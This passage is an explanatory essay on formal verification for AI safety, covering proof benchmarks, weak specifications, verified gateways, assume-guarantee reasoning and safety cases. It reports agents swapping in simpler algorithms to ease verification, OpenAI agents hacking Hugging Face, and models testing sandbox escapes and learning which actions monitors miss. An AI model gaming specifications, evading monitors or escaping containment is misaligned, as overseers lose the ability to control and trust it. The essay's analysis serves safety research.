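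Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories as successes, because one unproved specification can hide the bug that matters. The agents mostly failed on specifications that depend on facts about the whole program, such as that transfers between accounts never change the total amount of money. Proving these facts takes a library of intermediate results that many proofs can share. A typical proof by the best agent was about 1,100 lines long, and the seL4 proof is more than 400 times longer. The two use different proof languages, but verifying even a microkernel is clearly a much bigger job.

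The success rate falls further if the AI also has to write the specification. The system in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) starts from a programming problem described in English. It succeeded in 7.8% of its attempts on one set of Rust problems.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs from a given specification (Bursuc and colleagues) | Best single model in each language | 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust, 17.9% in Lean |
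| 423 of the same Lean tasks (Yao) | GPT-5.4, up to 50 calls | 95.0% |
| Classical algorithms (*AlgoVeri*) | GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% in Dafny, 12% in Rust, 12% in Lean |
| Whole repositories in Lean (Ye and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 63% (27 of 43) |
| Rust programs from English descriptions (Vempaty and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |

### A sorted list with nothing in it

*Formal Disco* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour: people inspect the specification and trust the verifier for the rest. That makes the specification the weak point. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the returned list *r* must be in order:

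> *r*[*i*] ≤ *r*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*

The AI could write a program that returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. Adding conditions helps, but it is easy to stop too early:

| The specification requires that the returned list | What a program may return for 3, 1, 2 |
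|---|---|
| is in order | An empty list |
| is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| is in order, as long as the input, and contains only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | Only 1, 2, 3 |

Even the last specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. The specifications allowed this because they included no speed requirements.

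Such errors also occur in practice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every returned element to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the program to return *every* common element. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language.

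Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their results, so Dafny had mostly proved basic facts, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a definition in the specification. A high verification rate is therefore informative only if the report also says what was proved.

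Their own system requires such a reference in every program, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A wrong specification is the most likely reason, although a failed test doesn't prove this.

### Formalising intent

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalisation* for translating what a user wants into checkable specifications. This is difficult mainly because only the user can say whether a specification is right. A partial solution is to test the specification on examples before anyone writes the program. It should accept a correct result and reject altered versions of that result.

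For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject altered results such as [], [1, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 3]. The condition "in order" rejects only [2, 1, 3], while the full specification rejects all three. An automated version of this test found the flaw in the "strong" specification, along with several others that human reviewers had missed. But it can detect only the kinds of error that somebody thinks to include, and an AI could deliberately leave a less obvious loophole.

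Another approach is to ask the user about ambiguous cases. For example, removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could give [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user whether one of those results is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

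This works well when users recognise the right answer, as most people do with a sorted list. It is harder for something like a microkernel because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, nobody can describe its correct behaviour briefly. ARIA's programme, which now focuses first on cybersecurity, is funding tools for this problem. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

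### What a proof can guarantee about a deployment

Some safety properties of an AI deployment are relatively easy to specify because they concern memory, files and network traffic. Suppose a hospital runs an AI system on its own computers to recommend doses. With enough effort, engineers could prove that:

- the AI's process can't read or change the memory of the program that controls the infusion pumps
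- the AI can open only the patient records on an approved list, and can't edit the list
- the network gateway sends at most 1 gigabyte of the AI's data a day, and only to approved addresses.

The limit on outgoing data can protect the AI's own weights. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and cannot be compressed further, sending them out through the gateway takes at least 1,000 days. The proof assumes that the gateway is the only way out. If the computer still has a wireless card, the theorem about the gateway remains true, but the weights can leave by another route.

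*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 people from industry, government and other organisations. It ranks permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, and formal verification of security properties, such as protection against unauthorised copying of data, ninth. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company whose products are closely related to both recommendations.

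None of these proofs covers the effects of a message that the rules allow. A gateway can guarantee that each recommendation has at most 200 characters and goes only to doctors on the ward. But "give 50 milligrams" may be right for one patient and fatal for another, and the gateway's proof does not distinguish the two cases. A message might also persuade a technician to connect the computer to another network, which would break the premise that the gateway is the only way out. To prove that no permitted message causes harm, engineers would need a definition of harm and a model of how people react, as in guaranteed safe AI.

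Stricter rules can reduce the problem. If the AI may only choose one of five standard doses, it has little opportunity to persuade anyone, though it can still choose the wrong dose. Verified software in the pump can also enforce a maximum dose, much as HACMS researchers used verified software to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area.

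## Which verification results can serve as premises of the larger theorems

A verified dose limit in an infusion pump holds whatever the AI recommends, so a theorem about the whole hospital could use it as a premise. Other verification results can do the same only if they match what the larger theorem assumes. The five kinds of hoped-for theorem and the three kinds of existing result compare as follows:

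| Statement | System | Environment | Property | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoped for: bound on harm | Any policy behind a verifier | A world model that includes people | Little harm | Probability of at most *b* |
| Hoped for: bound on regret | A learning procedure | Every environment in a large class | Little lost value by the user's standards | On average |
| Hoped for: lasting goals or corrigibility | An agent and its successors | Overseers, and the agent's own code | Keeps its goals, or accepts correction | Always, or with high probability |
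| Hoped for: honest debate | Systems that play close to optimally | A judge with little time | Correct answers | A low error rate |
| Hoped for: bound on outputs | One large trained network | A set or distribution of prompts | No catastrophic output | A proved or estimated probability |
| Existing: single decisions | One network with a few inputs | None | No forbidden choice | Every input in a set |
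| Existing: certificates | One policy and one machine | Known equations of motion | Reaches a target or avoids failure | Every trajectory, or a proved probability |
| Existing: verified software | One program | Hardware that works as described | Limits on what programs can read, write or send | Every run |

Many existing proofs cover every input or every run, which is often more than the hoped-for theorems require, but they fall short in the other three respects. A developer who wants the risk of a disaster to be below one in a million needs a theorem about disasters, and can accept a few bad inputs.

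A premise can be much smaller than the theorem it supports. It only has to cover one part of the system in the way the theorem requires:

| Hoped-for theorem | Premise that verification could supply | Nearest existing result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy causes harm with probability at most *b* in a world model | The policy meets its specification in the model, and every output passes through the verifier | Certificates for models with up to five state dimensions, and verified kernels such as seL4 | A world model that includes people, and a definition of harm |
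| A learning agent has low regret and avoids irreversible mistakes | The adviser or fallback policy never enters a trap | Safety filters based on barrier functions | A safe set for an environment the agent is still exploring |
| An agent accepts correction and builds successors that do too | The off-switch works, and the agent can't alter it | seL4's proof that no program can change data without permission | A proof that a trained network has the preferences the theorem assumes |
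| Honest answers win a debate | The judge's mechanical checks are correct | Small proof checkers such as Lean's kernel | Evidence that training leads to near-optimal play, and reliable human judgements |
| A trained network almost never produces a catastrophic output | Bounds on what each part of the network can do | Somani's proof about one circuit in a language model, and the Alignment Research Center's estimates for random networks | Short proofs or reliable estimates for large trained networks |

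The premise that current verification results best support is the assumption in Nayebi's corrigibility theorem that the off-switch is safe while the agent waits for approval. If engineers put the switch's program and the agent in separate partitions, the kernel's proof implies that the agent can't disable the program by writing to its memory. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail requires every answer to pass through it, which a verified gateway could ensure. In both cases, the verified part is ordinary software, and the theorem's assumptions about the AI itself still need support.

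Proofs about single decisions mostly help indirectly. The one about the hospital robot doesn't establish any of the five theorems, but it helped prove that the robot never hits a stationary object, and a proof of a bound on harm could use that result as a premise.

### Contracts between components

A proof about a hospital's use of AI would have to cover the AI, the gateway, the pump and the people who work with them. Checking everything together takes a lot of computation, because three components with 1,000 states each have a billion combined states. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s, lets engineers check the components separately. Each component has an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends. Engineers prove that each component meets its guarantee while its assumption holds, and then that the guarantees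 together imply the assumptions.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, express this as two conditions on a component. Let *s* be its state, *i* its input, *u*(*s*, *i*) its next state and *v*(*s*) its output. Then:

If *s* is safe and *i* meets the assumption, then *u*(*s*, *i*) is safe. If *s* is safe, then *v*(*s*) meets the guarantee.

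Two components can rely on each other's guarantees without circular reasoning if each guarantee about the next moment depends only on the present. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each is guaranteed to stay in its own half for the next tenth of a second if the other is in its own half now. If both start in their own halves, both are still there a tenth of a second later, so the guarantees apply again for the next tenth, and so on. If each robot were guaranteed only to be in its half whenever the other is in its own, both could leave at the same moment without breaking either guarantee.

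Some components need no guarantee. Suppose a gateway passes a dose to the pump only if it is 50 milligrams or less. The gateway assumes that nobody alters its code or limit, which the kernel guarantees as long as the hardware works. None of these assumptions involves the AI, so engineers can prove, without verifying the AI, that the pump never receives an order above 50 milligrams. But if another program assumes that the AI's summaries of patient records are accurate, the AI needs a guarantee of accuracy, which nobody knows how to prove.

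Capucci and Myers also give a rule for transferring a proof from a simple model to a more complicated system. Every state of the real system must correspond to a state of the model, and the correspondence must still hold after each step. A sound abstraction, like the corridor divided into squares, can meet this condition, but a model that is merely similar to the real system does not meet it.

### When stable parts make an unstable whole

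The same method works for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles into a resting state. For a component that receives an input *a*, Capucci and Myers require a function *V* with

> rate of change of *V* ≤ α(*a*) − κ(*V*)

Here α(*a*) is zero when there is no input, and κ grows with *V*. A large input can therefore make *V* rise, but once the input stops, *V* falls back towards zero. The difficulty is that each component's output is often another component's input.

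Suppose two robots carry a bed along a corridor, one at each end. Their distances from the centre line are *x* and *y*. Each robot steers back towards the line, but the bed also pulls it to the side its partner is on, with a strength *c*:

> *x*′ = −*x* + *cy*
>
> *y*′ = −*y* + *cx*

For the first robot, take *V* = *x*². Its rate of change is −2*x*² + 2*cxy*, which is at most −*x*² + *c*²*y*², because 2*cxy* is never more than *x*² + *c*²*y*². So the first robot stays close to the line as long as the second one does, and the same proof works for the second robot. Adding the two inequalities gives

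> rate of change of (*x*² + *y*²) ≤ −(1 − *c*²)(*x*² + *y*²)

If *c* is 0.5, the right-hand side is negative and the bed returns to the centre. If *c* is 1.2, the right-hand side is positive, so the inequality no longer proves that the bed returns, and in this case the bed does drift. If both robots start 1 centimetre to the left, they are 7 centimetres off centre after ten seconds and 55 centimetres off after twenty. Each robot's proof is still correct, but its assumption about the other robot no longer holds.

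Each connection between components generally uses up some of the decrease in *V*, and the proof requires some to be left over. Capucci and Myers' rule adds up the amounts used, so if ten connections each use up 15% of the decrease, the proof fails, although the system may still be stable.

Their work, which ARIA supported, provides the algebra for combining such proofs. They hope to extend it to supermartingale certificates, and they leave practical tools for future work. Even a finished tool would need a contract for every component. When an AI influences its overseers, who then decide how to retrain it, the two sides also form a loop in which each responds to the other, but nobody has measured the strength of that connection or knows whether a single number could describe it.

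### The weakest premise

When the premises are uncertain, their chances of being wrong add to the proved risk:

> P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Take the supermartingale certificate for the delivery robot's backlog, which bounds the risk of failure in one shift at 0.0078. If there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, the overall bound is about 0.058. Improving the proof barely changes this:

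| Improvement | Proved risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0078 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| Use the exact risk instead of a bound | 0.0068 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| Prove that failure is impossible in the model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Halve the doubt about the model | 0.0078 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Use a looser certificate that covers a range of models | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

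The last row is for the certificate that holds whenever the chance of the backlog rising is at most 0.36, on the assumption that this wider range reduces the doubt from 5% to 1%. The overall bound is about half as high, even though the proved risk is more than twice as high.

These bounds assume the worst case whenever the model is wrong. Suppose engineers knew that the only alternative to the model was one where the backlog rises with probability 0.4 and the true risk is 0.042. The overall risk would then be at most 0.95 × 0.0078 + 0.05 × 0.042, or just under 0.01. Finding out what happens when the model is wrong can therefore be more useful than improving the proof for when it is right.

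A tighter proof matters more over long periods. If the robot works 100 independent shifts, a risk of 0.0078 per shift gives a 54% chance of at least one failure. The chance that the model is wrong is still 5%, because all the shifts use the same model. Similarly, if ten proofs all assume that the processor works correctly, the doubt about that assumption counts only once.

The 5% figure is usually somebody's judgement, which tests can support but not prove. Engineers have enough experience to make a reasonable guess for a delivery robot in one hospital. They have much less experience with an AI that acts in many settings and is more capable than any earlier system.

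### A policy that keeps learning

Most verification results are about a fixed policy and no longer apply after further training. One response is to verify the policy again after every update. The 186 standard verification problems for the ACAS Xu networks have a time limit of 116 seconds each, so checking them all takes at most six hours, although some may end without an answer. More computing power would help.

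A verification result for a fixed network would not be enough for an agent that keeps learning. That agent needs a different design, such as a verified safety filter that doesn't depend on how the network works. Engineers can build these filters for machines with a known safe set. A filter for an AI that sends messages would have to recognise harmful ones, so it would need a definition of harm.

Fixed weights don't fully solve the problem either, because an AI agent's behaviour can still change if it stores notes from one task and reads them before the next. A proof would then have to cover everything the notes could contain. Erasing the notes regularly, as in the safety case for debate, makes the proof easier but also makes the agent less useful.

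Regret bounds avoid these difficulties because they are about the learning procedure. But they cover procedures that researchers designed for the proof, and developers train large networks in other ways. Applying the bounds to those networks would require a new theory of what training produces. The theorem about the Predictor in LawZero's design shows what such a theory might look like, but it depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate for a real system.

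### A world without known equations

Certificates rely on equations that describe how the system moves. More computing power would extend certificates to somewhat larger systems. Kong and colleagues needed 32 hours for a five-dimensional system, 27 times as long as for a four-dimensional one. If each further dimension multiplied the time by 27, ten dimensions would take more than 50,000 years. A computer a million times faster would take about three weeks for ten dimensions, but more than 27,000 years for 14.

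Researchers could avoid some of this growth by dividing a large system into small parts with contracts between them. Each part's contract needs to describe only what the other parts send it. For example, the pump's contract must state the largest dose that the gateway will pass on, but not how the AI chose the dose.

Critics doubt guaranteed safe AI partly because neither faster computers nor contracts can supply equations for human behavior. The field lacks a set of assumptions about people that is reliable and still strong enough to prove something useful. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe part of the world and leave the rest open, have the right form. But nobody has shown how to state such an assumption about, say, a whole society's response to a new technology.

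A developer can also make the environment smaller by isolating the AI in a data centre, so that it affects the world mainly through the files that people take out. This works best for tasks whose results people can check before using them.

### From outputs to harm

No verifier, however fast, can prove that an AI is harmless until someone has specified what counts as harm. That specification requires a new concept, or at least a definition good enough for a particular setting.

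A safety theorem also requires a link between the AI's outputs and their effects, and that link often depends on people. Suppose an AI recommends the wrong dose for 1% of patients, and a trial shows that nurses catch 95% of its errors. About one patient in 2,000 then gets a wrong dose. If the AI later learns to give more convincing explanations and nurses catch only half the errors, ten times as many patients get a wrong dose. A theorem would need a guarantee about the nurses that holds for every message the AI could send, but the trial covered only the messages it did send.

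A proof about an AI's outputs is easier to connect to safety when those outputs are restricted. If the AI can choose only among five standard doses, and pharmacists have confirmed that each is safe for every patient on the ward, it doesn't matter how persuasive the AI is. The specification must also limit the total, because ten safe doses in one hour can add up to an overdose. A proof that the AI obeys both limits comes close to proving that it can't cause an overdose. The AI could still give too little medicine.

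### From small networks to frontier models

The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Some narrow statements about large models can already be proved, and more computing power and better tools will make more of them provable. The obstacle to proving broad statements is noise in the trained weights, which Gross and colleagues found even in tiny transformers. Broad statements may therefore require networks designed for verification, or a substitute for proof such as heuristic estimates.

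In 2021, an Anthropic employee with a background in software testing and verification argued in an online discussion that safety proofs for large models would not work. The employee offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve a much easier problem, involving a standard image network that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants had to prove, without running the network, how much the probability of any label could change if the last binary digit of one pixel's value changed.

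An upper bound on how much a network can enlarge a change is easy to compute from the weights, by multiplying together the most that each layer can enlarge it, but this bound is usually too loose to be useful. If each of 50 layers could at most double a change, the bound would be about 10¹⁵ times the original change, while a probability can never change by more than 1.

Another participant suggested choosing the weights so that the proof becomes trivial. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. The first layer could use weights so extreme that the computer's rounding turns every value up to 127 into 0 and every higher value into 1. Changing the last binary digit turns 127 into 126, or 128 into 129, but never moves a value across that boundary. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input, and the largest possible change in its output is zero. The challenger was willing to pay if this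 worked, but considered it very different from the safety proofs that people care about.

Reducing every pixel of the input image to black or white is a good example of design for verification, because it works however large the rest of the network is. However, it discards most of the information in the image. That hardly matters for handwritten digits, but a doctor could not use a medical scan treated this way.

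The challenger argued more generally that proofs about simpler approximations can't give reliable guarantees about large models with complex behaviour. The challenger also pointed out that realistic assumptions about people, who are biased, are hard to formalise, and that attacks such as Rowhammer happen outside the proof's model of the computer. Kosoy replied that nobody intends to prove theorems about particular datasets. In her view, researchers should develop a theory from general assumptions about the world and people, for instance that people are approximately rational. They should also design systems that make proofs easier, and the system itself could produce some of the proofs as it runs.

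She described a sequence of four stages, with feedback from each to the earlier ones:

1. Researchers develop theoretical models.
2. They combine the theory with experiments to get models that describe real systems.
3. Engineers build a system while keeping track of every difference between the models and reality, and make sure that the differences are small or don't matter.
4. They test the system in many ways, and formal verification is one of them.

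In Kosoy's plan, formal verification comes late and checks a system that people already have reasons to trust. The challenger agreed that being able to state theorems about artificial general intelligence is necessary, but thought it was far from sufficient. Kosoy thought they might disagree more about degree than about kind.

Capucci and Myers' rule for simple models supports part of each position. A proof about a simple model transfers to a large system if the two correspond exactly at every step. Nobody has such a correspondence between a large network and a theorist's idealised agent, so the challenger is right about current models. Kosoy's third stage is meant to replace the exact correspondence with a limit on the differences, a reasonable goal that nobody has yet reached for a frontier model.

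Verification tools have improved since then, but each of the 2025 competition's questions about changes to one pixel value concerns a single given image, while the prize question covered every possible pair of images. The challenger also offered to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040, and nothing so far suggests that the challenger would lose.

### Proofs in a safety case

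*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but says that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. It gives a more hopeful assessment of proofs that AI-written code, the software around an AI, or containment measures meet precise specifications. Its long-term goal is numerical limits on risk, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

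Until then, a proof is most likely to be useful as one part of a safety case, like the one that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine proofs with tests, inspections and expert judgement. The premises of a theorem are then a list of claims that need other evidence. For the 50-milligram limit, the case might look like this:

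| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gateway never passes on a dose above 50 milligrams | Proof about its code |
| The AI can't change the gateway's code or limit | The kernel's proof |
| The processor behaves as the proofs assume | Hardware tests, and protection against attacks such as Rowhammer |
| The pump receives doses only from the gateway | Inspection of the wiring |
| A dose of 50 milligrams is safe for every patient on the ward | Judgement of pharmacists, and clinical trials |

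The proofs settle the first two claims, and a careful reviewer should spend most of the available time on the other three.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four types of argument that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that the system is completely unable to cause one, and another is that control measures are strong enough to prevent it. Verification can contribute to both. An AI that can only choose between five harmless doses is a small example of inability, and the partitions in seL4 are a control measure. Current proofs have much less to offer arguments that a system can be trusted despite its capabilities, because those arguments would need proofs about the goals or honesty of a large trained network.

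OpenAI wants safety cases to cover training as well as deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

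The proposed safeguards are mostly practical. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include sandboxes that developers repeatedly try to break, live monitoring, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

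Some of these safeguards are good candidates for proof because their requirements are exact. Take the automatic pause:

> If an alert has gone *T* minutes without an acknowledgement, the training run is paused.

Engineers could prove that the software controlling the run pauses it whenever the monitor raises an alert, and that nobody can overwrite the stored records. They can't prove in the same way that the monitor raises an alert whenever an agent does something dangerous. If the monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions, even a perfect pause mechanism can stop at most 95% of them. If an agent learns which actions the monitor misses, the share stopped could be much lower.

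OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases as a process. It had also rebuilt its research systems after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. OpenAI tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to escape.

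Such tests are a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but they have the same limit as the hospital robot's collision-free trips. A future model may find an attack that today's strongest models can't. A proof of isolation would cover every attack within its model of the computer, including those nobody has thought of. The environment would also be relatively simple to describe, because the network has no live connection to the outside. Verifying a complex system like a large training cluster would be a far bigger job than verifying seL4, though developers could start with the small parts that the isolation depends on. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough. That would be true even of a verified sandbox, because people eventually take the model out and use it.

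Proofs could also help outsiders check a developer's claims. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published how its models' scores have changed over time, but outsiders can't verify the numbers. A cryptographic proof like the one in *Sable* could in principle show that a score came from particular weights and a particular text, without revealing the weights. Regulators would still have to decide whether the text was a fair test and whether the safeguards were adequate for a model with that score.
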